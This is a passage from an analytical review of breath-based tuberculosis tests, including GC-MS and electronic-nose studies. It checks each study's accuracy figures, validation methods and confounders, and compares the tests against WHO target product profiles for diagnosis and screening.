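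The pilot's main contribution was its chemical analysis. Every two seconds, the instrument sent whatever had left the first chromatography column through a short second one with a different coating, which separated compounds that had left the first together. This gave 2,549 features, or 1,513 without contaminants. The same 22 features helped to separate the groups in all three random forests, each trained on a different selection of features. Beccaria and colleagues do not report accuracy on people left out of training.

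One of the 22 was 2-butyl-1-octanol, which is also on the Botswana list. It occurred in 12 of the 14 TB patients and 10 of the 20 controls. However, almost all the hydrocarbons among the 22 were more abundant in the controls. In Botswana the pattern was the opposite, with four alkanes as markers of TB.

Diabetes is a more useful illness to have in the control group because it changes the breath and makes TB more likely. In *Breathomics for diagnosing tuberculosis in diabetes mellitus patients*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used the same type of mass spectrometer at the same Shenzhen hospital to compare 97 people who had both diseases with 93 who had only diabetes. On test data, XGBoost had a sensitivity of 88.5% and a specificity of 100%.

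The results Xu and colleagues report need checking. The test set had 28 people with TB and 29 without, and no whole number of patients out of 28 gives the reported sensitivity of 88.5%. With that sensitivity and the reported specificity, accuracy should be about 94%, but the paper gives 90.2%. It also reports perfect sensitivity and specificity for a random forest but only 96.8% accuracy, which is impossible if all three figures refer to the same predictions.

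A signal at mass 106 separated the groups almost perfectly by itself, with an AUC of 0.997. It was lower in the people with TB, and the researchers saw the same difference in another 20 people from each group. They could not identify the compound. In the earlier study of 1,405 people, the signal did not differ between TB patients and controls. Xu and colleagues take this as a hint that it is specific to TB combined with diabetes.

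It is at least as likely that the people with diabetes alone had been exposed to more xylene, a solvent in paint and petrol, or benzaldehyde, an almond flavouring. Both weigh 106 units, so greater exposure to either would produce the same signal. The researchers collected all the breath in a consistent environment, but participants may have spent the preceding days in different wards. Measuring the air in those wards would help to show which explanation is right.

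Lung cancer is a harder comparison because it also affects the lungs and can cause the same cough and weight loss. Setlhare and colleagues distinguished tuberculosis from lung cancer with 88% accuracy, and lung cancer from healthy controls with 80% accuracy. In the second comparison, the model detected 82% of the cancer samples, and 90% of the samples it labelled as cancer were correct. Together with the 80% accuracy, these figures imply a specificity of only about 75%. A test on as few as 11 cancer samples and four control samples could produce them.

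Oddly, the model separated two lung diseases more accurately than it separated disease from health. Age could partly explain this. Lung cancer mostly affects people over 60, while the active TB patients in the group's other 2025 paper had an average age of 34. If hardly any of the cancer patients are as young as the TB patients, no statistical method can cleanly separate the effect of age from that of disease.

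### How an electronic nose works

An electronic nose replaces the mass spectrometer with a few gas sensors, each of which responds to many compounds. Some devices use metal oxides whose electrical resistance changes when gas molecules react on their surface. Others use coated gold particles or vibrating quartz.

The quartz version uses a thin quartz disc that vibrates at a fixed frequency, for example 20 million times a second. When breath flows over the disc, some molecules stick to its coating and slow the vibration in proportion to their mass. At that frequency, one billionth of a gram spread over a square centimetre slows the disc by about 0.9 vibrations a second, which simple electronics can measure.

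The coatings determine which compounds the sensors respond to most strongly. Many are metalloporphyrins, ring-shaped molecules with a metal atom in the middle, like the haem that carries oxygen in blood. Changing the metal, for example from copper to zinc, changes how strongly the coating holds different compounds. No coating picks out a single compound, so a classifier learns which patterns of response across all the sensors are associated with TB.

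Different mixtures of compounds can produce the same reading on an electronic nose. In an invented example with two sensors, one unit of compound A shifts the first sensor by 2 and the second by 1. One unit of compound B shifts them by 1 and 2, and one unit of compound C shifts both by 1. A breath with one unit each of A and B then gives the reading (3, 3), and so does a breath with three units of C. If A and B come from TB and C comes from floor polish, a TB patient and a person exposed to polish can give the same reading. A third sensor may separate these two mixtures, but breath contains thousands of compounds and a typical nose has about ten sensors. Water vapour, which makes up several per cent of exhaled air, also affects many sensors.

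### Electronic noses in Botswana and Cameroon

In *Diagnosis of pulmonary tuberculosis and assessment of treatment response*, Zetola, Modongo and colleagues (2017) tested an electronic nose on TB patients in Botswana. The device had eight quartz sensors coated with metalloporphyrins. Before treatment, its sensitivity was 94.1% and its specificity was 90.0%. With 71 participants, those percentages are consistent with 48 of 51 patients and 18 of 20 controls being correctly classified. The specificity is very uncertain because there were so few controls, with a 95% interval from 68% to 99%.

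The controls had no symptoms and were all HIV-negative, while some patients had HIV, so the nose may have detected some effects of that infection or its treatment. The patients' signals also changed during TB treatment, and changed more in those without HIV. This suggests that the nose was responding to the illness or its treatment and not only to lasting differences between the groups.

In *On-Field Test of Tuberculosis Diagnosis through Exhaled Breath Analysis*, Ketchanji Mougang, Endale Mangamba and colleagues (2023) tested an improved version with 11 sensors on 46 patients and 38 healthy controls at a public hospital in Douala, Cameroon. They had confirmed TB in the patients with TB-LAMP, a sputum test that copies the bacterium's DNA and takes less than an hour.

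The researchers took several precautions that the Botswana group did not report in its published account of sampling. The patients had not started treatment. Everyone sat in the measurement room for at least ten minutes before giving a breath sample, and the researchers analysed each bag on the spot. They also measured patients and controls in random order, so that gradual sensor drift could not be mistaken for a difference between the groups.

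On test data, the nose had an accuracy of 88.0%, a sensitivity of 90.8% and a specificity of 85.7%. However, the researchers measured every bag three times, treated the readings as independent, and put a random 70% of all readings into training. About nine in ten test readings would have had at least one reading from the same bag in the training data. This leak probably inflated the results only slightly, because the classifier is just a weighted sum of the 11 sensors, which leaves it little room to memorise 84 people. Its accuracy on the training data was also hardly higher, at 89.8%.

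#### Sixteen people with an uncertain diagnosis

Ketchanji Mougang and colleagues then applied the model to 16 people with symptoms but a negative TB-LAMP result, doubtful cases that a two-gate study normally leaves out. Doctors concluded from X-rays and clinical examination that six had TB and ten did not. The model's results matched the doctors' conclusions for five of the six and eight of the ten. All ten people without TB had been coughing for more than two weeks, so a program that merely recognised a chronic cough would have classified them as having TB.

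Differences in body weight could also explain the result. The 46 TB patients had an average body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) of 19.5, close to underweight, while the healthy controls averaged 26.3. The ten coughing people without TB averaged 25.3, close to the controls, so an electronic nose that detected the chemistry of weight loss rather than TB would have classified most of them as not having TB. All 11 sensors also responded more strongly to patients than to controls on average, which could mean that the patients' breath simply contained more of many common compounds.

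There are too few results to tell which of these explanations is right. Eight correct results out of ten are compatible with a true specificity anywhere from 49% to 94%.

### Where the 98.5% from Egypt comes from

The best result in the review by Adão‐Araújo and colleagues is a sensitivity of 98.5% with a specificity of 100%, which they attribute to an Egyptian study by Mohamed and colleagues, *Qualitative analysis of biological tuberculosis samples* (2017). The review lists the sample type as breath, but the study's title refers more broadly to biological samples. According to Fu and colleagues, the Egyptian team used an electronic nose on blood, breath, sputum and urine from 260 TB patients and 240 healthy people, with sensitivity and specificity above 95%.

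Breath was one of four sample types. Neither account gives separate results for each type, so it is uncertain whether the 98.5% and 100% apply to breath alone. This matters because a result that depends on sputum would not help patients who cannot produce any.

The review reports 623 participants, but its confidence intervals are too wide for a test on that many people. They fit a test that classified 67 of 68 patients and all 55 controls correctly, which would also give the reported accuracy of 99.2%. These 123 people and the 500 whom Fu and colleagues mention add up to 623, so the team probably trained its program on the 500 and tested it on the 123. Testing on separate people is sound, but the controls were again healthy volunteers.

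### What the 2026 result adds

Fu and colleagues had already reached 93% accuracy on 430 people kept out of training, so the same figure on 87 samples, as reported by Physics World, adds little to the evidence that breath differs between TB patients and healthy people. Separating MDR-TB from other TB is newer, because none of the other studies described here tried to sort TB patients by drug resistance. The Cameroon team recorded only one rifampicin-resistant patient.

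Mpolokang and colleagues reported in 2025 that the two groups could be told apart by their breath. They believed they were the first to show this, but they did not test a classifier. The 2026 program assigned each sample to a group, so its errors can be counted.

Even without results for each group, the overall accuracy limits how many of those mistakes the program could have made. If it had recognised every control but could not tell the two groups of patients apart, it could have reached at most about 73% accuracy at the 2025 proportions, by labelling every patient as active TB. To reach 93%, it must have separated most of the MDR-TB samples from the rest. If the researchers tested each of the 87 samples once, about 23 came from MDR-TB patients and the program made six errors in total, so it classified at least 17 of the 23 correctly.

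It is unclear whether the program detected resistance, because the MDR-TB patients were in hospital and the other TB patients were not. The MDR-TB patients may also have been ill for longer, since resistance often develops during earlier, incomplete treatment. Longer illness can leave more lung damage. A better comparison group would be patients with drug-sensitive TB in the same isolation wards, with similar damage on their chest X-rays and similar treatment histories.

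## Tests on people with symptoms and on new groups of patients

Someone who comes to a clinic with a three-week cough may have TB, pneumonia, asthma, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) or lung damage from an old infection. A breath test would help if it could pick out the people who most need an Xpert test. But nearly all of these patients are ill, many have inflamed lungs or have lost weight, and some have already taken antibiotics, so the contrast between sick and healthy people that helped the classifiers in Shenzhen and Douala is much weaker.

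An early electronic nose in Bangladesh had a sensitivity of 93.5% and a specificity of 85.3% for telling TB patients from healthy people, according to *Sensitivity and specificity of an electronic nose in diagnosing pulmonary tuberculosis* (Saktiawati, Stienstra and colleagues, 2019). When the comparison group also included patients with other illnesses, sensitivity fell to 76.5%, while specificity stayed about the same, at 87.2%.

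Researchers who study people with symptoms also have to decide whether to include those who probably have TB but have no positive test. Leaving them out causes spectrum bias, but if they are included, researchers can't always tell whether the breath test or the diagnosis was wrong when the two disagree.

### Mass spectrometry in people with a cough

*Breath biomarkers of active pulmonary tuberculosis*, the 2010 study of 226 people with symptoms, took the first approach. Badola, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Volatile Organic Compound Identification-Based Tuberculosis Screening among TB Suspects*, quote its sensitivity as 84.0% and its specificity as 64.7%. In the invented clinic with 20 TB patients among 100 people, the test would find about 17 of the 20 and wrongly flag 28 of the other 80. The clinic would need 45 Xpert cartridges instead of 100 but would miss three patients.

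Those figures apply only to people whose culture, smear and chest X-ray were all positive or all negative. They exclude patients with a positive culture and a negative smear, the kind Xpert most often misses. Adão‐Araújo and colleagues also list the study among six that reported no validation, so the figures may partly reflect how well the model fitted the data used to build it.

Two years later, the same group tested a six-minute version on 251 people in the Philippines, Britain and India. Sensitivity was 71.2% and specificity 72%. If 5% of the people tested had TB, only about one in eight positive results would be correct.

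After their pilot in Haiti, Beccaria and colleagues published a 2019 study of 50 adults in South Africa, and this time the people without TB had symptoms too. The model identified every TB patient in its test set but correctly ruled out TB in only 60% of the others. With only 50 participants in the study, the test set must have been small, and 60% could mean as few as three people out of five. Adão‐Araújo and colleagues report an AUC of at least 0.96 for the study's random forest, so the cut-off for diagnosing TB may have been too low.

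### Children

Bobak and colleagues recruited every eligible child admitted to hospital in Cape Town with suspected TB between April and December 2017. Each had a cough and at least one other warning sign, such as weight loss or a relative with TB. Of the 31 children, ten had TB confirmed by culture or Xpert, and ten had another lung infection and recovered without TB treatment. Doctors treated the remaining 11 for TB although no test had found the bacteria.

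The researchers used the first two groups to choose four compounds and train a random forest. In cross-validation, it correctly classified eight of the ten children with TB and all ten of the others. These results are probably too optimistic, because the researchers appear to have chosen the compounds using all 20 children before cross-validating. As a check, they repeated the analysis with four random compounds, and the AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.60. But that comparison doesn't measure the bias from choosing compounds this way, because they picked the random ones without using the diagnoses.

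The 11 unconfirmed cases are a better test because they were not used to choose the compounds. The model classified nine of them as TB. A breath test would be most valuable for children like these. All 11 improved during TB treatment, but many lung infections clear up by themselves, so improvement doesn't prove that a child had TB. The group also included nobody known to be free of TB, so the result can't show how often the model gives false alarms.

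Another possibility is that the model detects TB infection of any kind, including latent infection. Of the 17 children with confirmed or unconfirmed TB who had a skin test result, 14 tested positive, while all ten children with other infections tested negative.

In their review, Adão‐Araújo and colleagues found only one breath study devoted to children under five. In that study, Bijker and colleagues (2024) used a hand-held, battery-powered electronic nose on 118 Kenyan children with symptoms of TB. Their best model had an AUC of 0.73. At the chosen cut-off, its sensitivity was 86% (95% interval 62% to 96%) and its specificity was 42%. Adão‐Araújo and colleagues count only 79 children, probably because Bijker and colleagues trained the model on confirmed and unlikely cases and left out the doubtful ones.

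Even a specificity of 42% could be of some use in this age group. If ten of 100 children had TB, about 39 children would test negative with the electronic nose and could avoid a stomach tube or an inhaled salt-water mist. One or two of them would have TB.

### A hand-held electronic nose in Indonesia

Saktiawati and colleagues tested the Aeonose, a hand-held electronic nose made by the Dutch eNose Company. The patient wears a nose clamp and breathes through the device for five minutes, while a carbon filter keeps out vapours from the room. Three metal-oxide sensors take readings as they cycle through 32 temperature steps between 260 and 340 °C, because gases react differently at different temperatures. A neural network, a program that passes its inputs through layers of adjustable weights, then classifies the readings as TB or not TB.

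The researchers enrolled 360 consecutive patients with suspected TB in Yogyakarta and 40 healthy people from the same neighbourhoods. After exclusions, 327 participants remained. To decide who had TB, the researchers combined symptoms, three smears, a culture, a chest X-ray and at least 18 months of follow-up. By this standard, 85 patients had TB and 57 did not. Another 43 probably had it and 102 probably did not. The researchers trained the network on the 85 patients with TB, the 57 without it and the healthy people.

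The paper's main result is a sensitivity of 78% and a specificity of 42% in 287 patients, but 142 of these patients were also in the training data. Among the other 145, the network gave a positive result for 28 of the 43 who probably had TB (65%) and 61 of the 102 who probably did not (60%), so a positive result was almost no help in telling the two groups apart.

The researchers kept the doubtful cases for this test, so some of the labels may be wrong. Of the 43 patients who probably had TB, 33 had a negative culture. But doubtful labels can't fully explain the errors, because the network also misclassified many of the clear cases it had trained on. It flagged 13 of the 40 healthy people (33%) and 31 of the 57 patients who definitely had some other lung disease (54%).

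The study left out people who had had TB before, because their breath often resembled that of people with active TB. In a clinic, many of these former patients would probably get false positive results. Excluding them from testing would not be practical, since Ketchanji Mougang and colleagues report that about 40% of their TB patients in Cameroon had relapsed after earlier treatment.

### A breath analyser in India

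Badola and colleagues obtained much better results in Dehradun with the TSI-3000(I), an analyser from the Canadian company Technoscan. The patient breathes out hard seven to ten times onto a coated card. The machine heats the card to release the compounds, charges them electrically and measures how fast they drift through a gas. Within 20 seconds of the analysis, the screen shows red for TB or green for no TB.

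The team tested 334 consecutive outpatients with suspected TB and compared the results with those of Truenat, a rapid DNA test. The analyser was positive for 133 of the 139 people with a positive DNA test (95.7%) and negative for 178 of the 195 with a negative one (91.3%). It performed about equally well in younger and older adults.

This is the best result from a study of this size that recruited people with suspected TB, but the patients may have been relatively easy to classify. The researchers excluded people whom doctors had diagnosed with TB on symptoms alone and people who had had TB before. People could also join because of recent contact with a TB patient or an abnormal X-ray, so some of the 195 may have had no cough. Badola and colleagues don't list the illnesses these people had, and they label them healthy controls in one table.

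The paper also doesn't describe which samples the manufacturer used to train the program, or whether the cut-off was fixed before the study began. The study is a strong external validation if the program was finished beforehand, but the figures are too high if the manufacturer adjusted the program to these patients.

### A sensor for a single compound

In *Integration of Electrochemical Sensing and Machine Learning to Detect Tuberculosis* (2024), Jeppson, Rasmussen and colleagues aimed to detect only methyl nicotinate, one of the compounds that Nawrath and colleagues had found above TB cultures. They pumped ten litres of breath through a copper salt solution and put a drop of the solution on a disposable electrode. As the voltage changes, the copper ions gain or lose electrons, which produces peaks in the current. Methyl nicotinate binds to copper and lowers some of those peaks.

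Researchers tested 57 adults in Kampala, Uganda, who had been coughing for at least two weeks. Forty-two had TB. A program trained on part of the group reached 78% accuracy on the rest, with 71% sensitivity and 100% specificity. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 18 people, in which the program correctly classified ten of the 14 people with TB and all four without it. Labelling all 18 as having TB would also have been 78% accurate.

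The AUC of 0.96 is more encouraging. Pairing each of the 14 TB patients with each of the four people without TB gives 56 pairs, and the program ranked about 54 of them correctly, so a different cut-off might have missed fewer patients. But the result is very uncertain because only four people did not have TB, and the 95% interval for specificity starts at 40%.

It is also unclear whether the sensor measured methyl nicotinate. When the researchers added the compound to healthy people's breath, the largest changes were in the second peak and a small shoulder beside it, but the program relied most on the first peak. Other compounds in breath may also react with copper, and the team did not use a second method to measure methyl nicotinate in any patient's breath.

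### Paraguay, from 91% to 52% sensitivity

Coronel Teixeira and colleagues first tested the Aeonose in Paraguay in 2017, on TB patients, people with asthma or COPD, and healthy volunteers. Sensitivity was 91% and specificity 93%. Saktiawati and colleagues quote 88% and 92% for the same study, probably from a different stage of the analysis.

The group then took the device to the national referral hospital for lung disease in Asunción. *The accuracy of an electronic nose to diagnose tuberculosis* (Coronel Teixeira, Gómez and colleagues, 2023) describes 107 patients aged 15 or over, nearly all of whom had been ill for more than two weeks. Ninety-one had TB, and 16 had another illness, such as pneumonia or a flare-up of COPD.

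The eNose Company added 31 of the new patients to the old training data and retrained its neural network. On the combined 137 people, the network had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 84%. The company then classified the other 76 patients without knowing their diagnoses.

| | Has TB | Does not have TB | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nose flags the person | 34 | 7 | 41 |
| Nose clears the person | 31 | 4 | 35 |
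| Total | 65 | 11 | 76 |

The network classified 38 people correctly and 38 incorrectly, as one would expect from tossing a coin. Sensitivity was 52% and specificity 36%. TB was slightly more common among people the network classified as free of it (31 of 35, or 89%) than among those it classified as having it (34 of 41, or 83%). This reversal is probably due to chance, since only 11 people did not have TB.

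The test was well designed to expose such a failure. The manufacturer, which stood to benefit from a good result, made the predictions blind. The 31 patients added to the training data and the 76 test patients came from the same hospital and used the same device, so a change of hospital or device can't explain the errors.

#### The researchers' explanations

Coronel Teixeira and colleagues mainly blame antibiotics. Doctors often prescribe them to patients with a cough to see whether it is ordinary pneumonia, and 54 of the 76 had taken antibiotics other than TB drugs. The nose correctly classified 23 of these 54 (43%) and 15 of the other 22 (68%). Antibiotics may change the breath, for instance by killing gut bacteria, but patients who receive them may also be sicker in other ways. Even among those who had not taken antibiotics, accuracy was well below the 2017 figures.

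Age was the other factor linked to errors. The patients the nose misclassified had a median age of 44, compared with 35 for the rest. All seven people with false positives had pneumonia, and the researchers also suspect that the network was trained on too few people with that disease. This seems likely, because the 2017 study included none, and only five of the 31 patients added later did not have TB.

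The researchers found no significant effect of TB drugs, which about half the patients had started within the previous three days. But they compared everyone the nose classified correctly with everyone it misclassified, whether or not they had TB. If all 40 patients on TB drugs had TB, the nose detected it in 17 of them (43%), compared with 17 of the 25 TB patients not yet on treatment (68%). TB drugs may therefore have affected its accuracy, although many of these patients were also taking other antibiotics. In Shenzhen, Fu and colleagues found little difference between treated and untreated patients.

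Wrong diagnoses are a weaker explanation. About a quarter of the TB patients in the full group had no positive culture, and some of them may not have had TB. But the nose was wrong no more often on these patients than on those with a positive culture.

Coronel Teixeira and colleagues conclude that the device is better suited to ruling out TB in simpler settings, where fewer people have taken antibiotics. But it missed nearly half of the TB patients in Asunción. It might do better in a village than in a referral hospital, but the 2023 data can't show whether it would.

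### Why the results differ so much

A useful test flags people with TB far more often than people without it. The table shows the share of each group that was flagged in the studies of people with suspected TB. For Indonesia, it includes only patients the network was not trained on.

| Study | People with TB flagged | People without TB flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| *Breath biomarkers of active pulmonary tuberculosis* | 84% | 35% |
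| Beccaria and colleagues, 2019 | 100% | 40% |
| Bobak and colleagues | 80% (8 of 10) | 0% (0 of 10) |
| Bijker and colleagues | 86% | 58% |
| Saktiawati and colleagues | 65% (28 of 43) | 60% (61 of 102) |
| Badola and colleagues | 96% (133 of 139) | 9% (17 of 195) |
| Jeppson and colleagues | 71% (10 of 14) | 0% (0 of 4) |
| Coronel Teixeira and colleagues | 52% (34 of 65) | 64% (7 of 11) |

Two of the three studies with few false alarms each had ten or fewer people without TB, and the third, from India, excluded patients with doubtful diagnoses. Researchers in Indonesia and Paraguay included such patients and tested the network on people who were not in its training data. Both teams used an electronic nose called the Aeonose, which performed about as well as chance. Its three sensors may therefore be part of the problem, and a mass spectrometer might do better with the same patients.

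External validation is rare in this field. Adão‐Araújo and colleagues count four studies out of 19 that used independent data. One is the 2023 study from Paraguay. In another, from 2012, Kolk and colleagues tested 171 South African adults with symptoms, combining GC-MS with an SVM as the Botswana group later did. The other two, by Xu and colleagues in Shenzhen and Ketchanji Mougang and colleagues in Douala, each took their extra patients from the same hospital as their training data.

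#### The fall from 85% to 41%

Adão‐Araújo and colleagues also warn that accuracy can fall from 85% to as low as 41% when researchers apply a model to new groups of patients. They cite *Overoptimism in cross-validation when using partial least squares-discriminant analysis for omics data* (Rodríguez-Pérez, Fernández and Marco, 2018), but that paper doesn't contain these figures and isn't about TB or breath. It uses simulated data, gene activity in breast tumours, and mass spectra from people with ovarian or prostate cancer.

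Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues showed how cross-validation can overstate a model's accuracy. They generated random data with random labels, so no model could have a true accuracy above 50%. They tried models of different complexity, kept the one with the best cross-validation score and reported that same score. With 50 samples, the average score reached 67% to 70% in the worst case, when there were about as many features as training samples. With 18 samples, single runs sometimes exceeded 90%.

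In the breast cancer data, the most optimistic form of cross-validation gave an average accuracy of 69%, compared with 60% on patients set aside for testing. The Paraguayan network's accuracy fell further, from about 82% on its training group to 50%. Choosing the model with the best results could account for part of that drop, but the rest probably came from differences between the patients.

In the simulations, the inflation shrank again when features far outnumbered samples. This is reassuring for the Botswana study, which used 1,867 features, but the simulations had at most 100 features and used a different algorithm.

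The review may have confused this paper with another whose first author is Rodríguez-Pérez. *Instrumental drift removal in GC-MS data for breath analysis* (2018) describes a search for signs of COPD in breath. The researchers corrected their measurements for gradual changes in the instrument and found nine peaks that together had an AUC of 0.75. The model worked on blind samples collected soon afterwards but failed on patients six months later.

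The Botswana group uses the same kind of instrument, so its classifier could fail in the same way. The group could check this by collecting samples from new patients several months after training and classifying them with the unchanged model.

### Following patients through treatment

Breath tests might also show whether treatment is working. At a conference in Copenhagen in November 2025, Liang Fu of the Shenzhen group presented the study of about 60 TB patients in South Africa, who gave breath samples through a mask called AveloMask. According to *AI tools poised to transform global TB detection*, Fu said the test can track recovery and show early when a patient is doing well, which could let doctors shorten treatment safely. The article gives no accuracy figures.

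Comparing patients with themselves removes many of the confounders in the Botswana study. A patient's sex and genes stay the same from one month to the next, and smoking habits and household cooking fuel usually do too, so they are unlikely to explain a change in the patient's breath.

The design can't separate the effects of the disease from those of other things that change along with it. Over the same weeks, patients take TB drugs, regain their appetite, put on weight and perhaps leave hospital, and the instrument may drift. Acetone, for example, should fall as patients eat more, whatever illness they are recovering from. This is a smaller problem for monitoring than for diagnosis, because the doctor already knows the patient has TB and mainly wants to know whether treatment is working.

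However, a monitoring test must identify the patients whose treatment is failing. Suppose six of the 60 patients still have live bacteria in their sputum after two months on the same drugs as everyone else. Their breath should have changed less than that of the other 54, but a test that only detected the drugs would classify all 60 as recovering.

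## What a breath test must achieve to be used in clinics

WHO publishes target product profiles to tell manufacturers what health services need from a new test. Each profile sets minimum and ideal values for accuracy, price, speed and ease of use, and two of them apply to breath tests. *Target product profile for tuberculosis diagnosis and detection of drug resistance* (2024) covers tests accurate enough to justify starting treatment. *Target product profiles for tuberculosis screening tests* (2025) covers tests that identify who should have a diagnostic test. The thresholds differ so much that a breath test could easily meet one profile and fail the other.

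### The 2024 profile for diagnosis

*WHO target product profile for TB detection at peripheral settings* (Kohli, Korobitsyn and colleagues, 2025) explains how WHO's advisers chose the figures. They grouped tests by how much equipment each needs. The table gives the minimum requirements for tests that don't use sputum, with liquid culture as the reference.

| Type of test | Where staff can use it | Minimum sensitivity | Maximum price per test |
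|---|---|---:|---:|
| Low complexity | Small laboratories and some clinics | 80% | $8 |
| Near point of care | Clinics without a laboratory, preferably on battery power | 75% | $6 |
| Point of care | Anywhere, without an instrument | 65% | $4 |

WHO accepts lower sensitivity from simpler tests because they reach more patients. Suppose 100 people with TB seek care. If only 70 reach a laboratory and produce sputum, a test with 90% sensitivity finds 63. If every clinic stocks a dipstick test with 65% sensitivity, it finds 65, because all 100 can be tested. WHO's advisers modelled this trade-off for India, Kenya and South Africa.

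Specificity must exceed 98% for every type of test, because a positive result leads to treatment, often on the same day. The result should be ready within an hour, and any instrument should cost less than $2,000.

### The 2025 profile for screening

In August 2025, WHO announced the screening profile and named the shortage of cheap, accurate tools as the main obstacle to screening more people (WHO, 2025). The profile describes three kinds of test, and WHO lists exhaled breath among the samples that are easy enough to collect.

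| Kind of screening test | Minimum sensitivity and specificity | Ideal sensitivity and specificity | Maximum price |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accurate test used alone | 90% and 80% | 95% and 95% | $3 |
| Sensitive test followed by another screening test | 90% and 60% | 95% and 85% | $2 |
| Specific test for places that health services hardly reach | 60% and 98% | 70% and 98% | $2 |

The minimums apply to groups in which at least 1% of people have TB. WHO wanted about 5% of people sent for a diagnostic test to have TB, because developers have evaluated diagnostic tests in groups where at least 5% had it. It also wanted screening and diagnosis together to find at least 60% of all people with TB, or 50% for the third kind of test.

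Suppose 1,000 people are tested and ten have TB. An accurate test used alone flags nine of the ten and 198 people without TB, so 4.3% of the people it flags have TB, slightly below the target. A sensitive test with 60% specificity flags nine patients and 396 people without TB, too many to refer for confirmatory testing. WHO's model therefore adds a chest X-ray with 85% sensitivity and 70% specificity, which reduces the 405 people flagged to about 126, seven or eight of whom have TB. The specific test flags only 26 people but misses four of the ten patients.

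A screening result should take less than 30 minutes, and ideally less than five.

#### Who should take a screening test

WHO now uses "screening" for triage as well, but it says that people with signs or symptoms of TB should get a rapid diagnostic test without being screened first. Researchers in Yogyakarta, Dehradun and Asunción tested breath as a way to triage people with a cough. Where a clinic has enough rapid tests, it no longer needs this triage, and a breath test for people with symptoms would have to meet the stricter profile for diagnosis. Clinics that run short of cartridges may still need a way to decide who gets one.

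Most people screened in the wider community feel well. National surveys have found that about half of people with undiagnosed TB report no symptoms. Almost no breath studies have looked for TB in people without symptoms.

### The same test in three populations

The two profiles lead to opposite verdicts on a hypothetical breath test with 93% sensitivity and 93% specificity. Suppose that 1,000 people take it.

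| Share with TB | Patients found | False alarms | Share of positives who have TB |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 93 of 100 | 63 | 60% |
| 1% | About 9 of 10 | 69 | 12% |
| 0.25% | 2 or 3 | 70 | 3% |

If 100 of 1,000 people tested have TB, roughly the share a clinic might see among people with a cough, 93 of the 156 positive results are correct. A doctor who treated everyone with a positive result would give TB drugs to 63 people without TB. A test that just met the near-point-of-care minimum, with 75% sensitivity and 98% specificity, would find 75 of the 100 patients and give 18 false positives. The breath test finds more patients but fails the profile for diagnosis because it gives too many false positives.

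At a TB prevalence of 1%, only about nine of 79 positive results are correct, but the breath test does well as a screening test. It reduces the number of people who need a diagnostic test from 1,000 to 79 and misses about one patient. If the diagnostic test has a specificity of 98%, it rules out TB in all but one or two of the people with false positives. At a prevalence of 0.25%, the level WHO set for its ideal test, fewer than 5% of people who test positive have TB.

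### Why the Botswana figure is neither measure

The 93% that Physics World reports can't take the place of either 93% in this example. It is an average over three groups:

accuracy = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + s₃a₃

Here s is a group's share of the samples, and a is the share of that group's samples that the program labels correctly. The researchers determined the groups' shares when they recruited participants. Controls supplied about 44% of the samples in 2025, but in a community with 1% prevalence, 99% of people have no TB. The formula also counts an MDR-TB patient labelled as active TB as an error, although detecting TB is enough for a screening test.

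At 93% accuracy, the share of positive results that are correct therefore depends on the type of error. If the program made six errors and all were patients labelled healthy, every positive result in the community with 1% prevalence would be correct. If all six were controls labelled ill, only about 6% of positive results would be correct.

Prevalence matters even more when testing for drug resistance. More than a quarter of the participants in the 2025 study had MDR-TB, but WHO's latest estimates imply that only about 3.5% of people who develop TB have a rifampicin-resistant form. At that rate, a breath test with 93% sensitivity and 93% specificity for resistance would correctly flag about 33 of every 1,000 TB patients and wrongly flag about 68, so about two thirds of its positive results would be false.

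### How the published breath tests measure up

Adão‐Araújo and colleagues screened 624 records for their January 2026 review and included 19 studies. Eight used electronic noses, four used GC-MS or a closely related technique, and two applied machine learning directly to mass spectra. The other five each used a different method, such as an antibody test or a search for bacterial DNA.

Sensitivity ranged from 52.3% to 98.5% and specificity from 36.4% to 100%. The 2023 test in Paraguay had the lowest figures for both, and the highest came from Egypt. Four studies had external validation, nine used only internal checks such as cross-validation, and six reported no validation.

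The reviewers judged only the ten studies they classed as near point of care. Eight reached the required sensitivity of 75%, but only the Egyptian study also had a specificity above 98%. That study's test was too slow, however, and the study included nobody with HIV. The reviewers allowed two hours for a result, twice as long as WHO does.

The other nine studies were left out because their methods were too complex for a small clinic, and the Botswana classifier would have been left out for the same reason.

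#### The verdict under the screening profile

Adão‐Araújo and colleagues describe their comparison as one for screening, but they took the thresholds from the 2024 profile for diagnosis. They finished searching for studies in June 2025, two months before the screening profile came out. Six of the ten studies meet the screening profile's minimum of 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, whereas only one met the diagnostic thresholds. The additional five are the studies of the Indian breath analyser, the electronic noses in Botswana, Cameroon and Bangladesh, and the first Paraguayan study. The Shenzhen mass spectrometer also passes on accuracy, but not on practicality.

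Most of these passing results are fragile. The Bangladeshi electronic nose meets the requirements only when the comparison group is healthy people. The first Paraguayan study has two published sensitivities, one above the 90% minimum and one below it, and the same device later did no better than chance.

The Indian result is the strongest. Even the lower ends of its 95% intervals, about 91% for sensitivity and 86% for specificity, meet both thresholds. But the participants had symptoms or another reason to suspect TB, and WHO's figures are for much healthier groups.

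Using healthy controls is less of a problem when evaluating a test for community screening than one for people with a cough, because most people screened in a community are healthy. The choice of TB patients is more of a problem, because nearly all those in these studies had felt ill enough to seek care. A test that responds to inflammation or weight loss would probably miss more of the people with TB who feel well. To measure how many it detects, researchers would have to take breath samples during a community survey. At 1% prevalence, they would need about 10,000 participants to include 100 people with TB.

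A specificity above 98% is also hard to prove. The Egyptian study reported 100%, but its 95% confidence interval starts at 93.5%. Researchers would need to test at least 189 people without TB, with no false positives, to put the whole interval above 98% by the Wilson method.

### From a GC-MS laboratory to a clinic

The 93% result came from a GC-MS system, which typically costs tens of thousands of dollars or more. WHO's limit for a diagnostic instrument is $2,000. Physics World calls a breath test "an ideal alternative for resource-limited settings", but this instrument is far too expensive for them.

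The instrument analyses one sample at a time, which limits how many tests can share its purchase price. If it costs $100,000 and runs for five years, 250 days a year, the purchase price adds $10 to each test at eight samples a day. Shortening the run to the 10-to-30-minute window might allow ten samples a day and reduce this to $8. Both figures exceed the $3 limit for a screening test, even before adding wages, helium, repairs and transport. Screening 1,000 people would also occupy the instrument for at least 100 working days.

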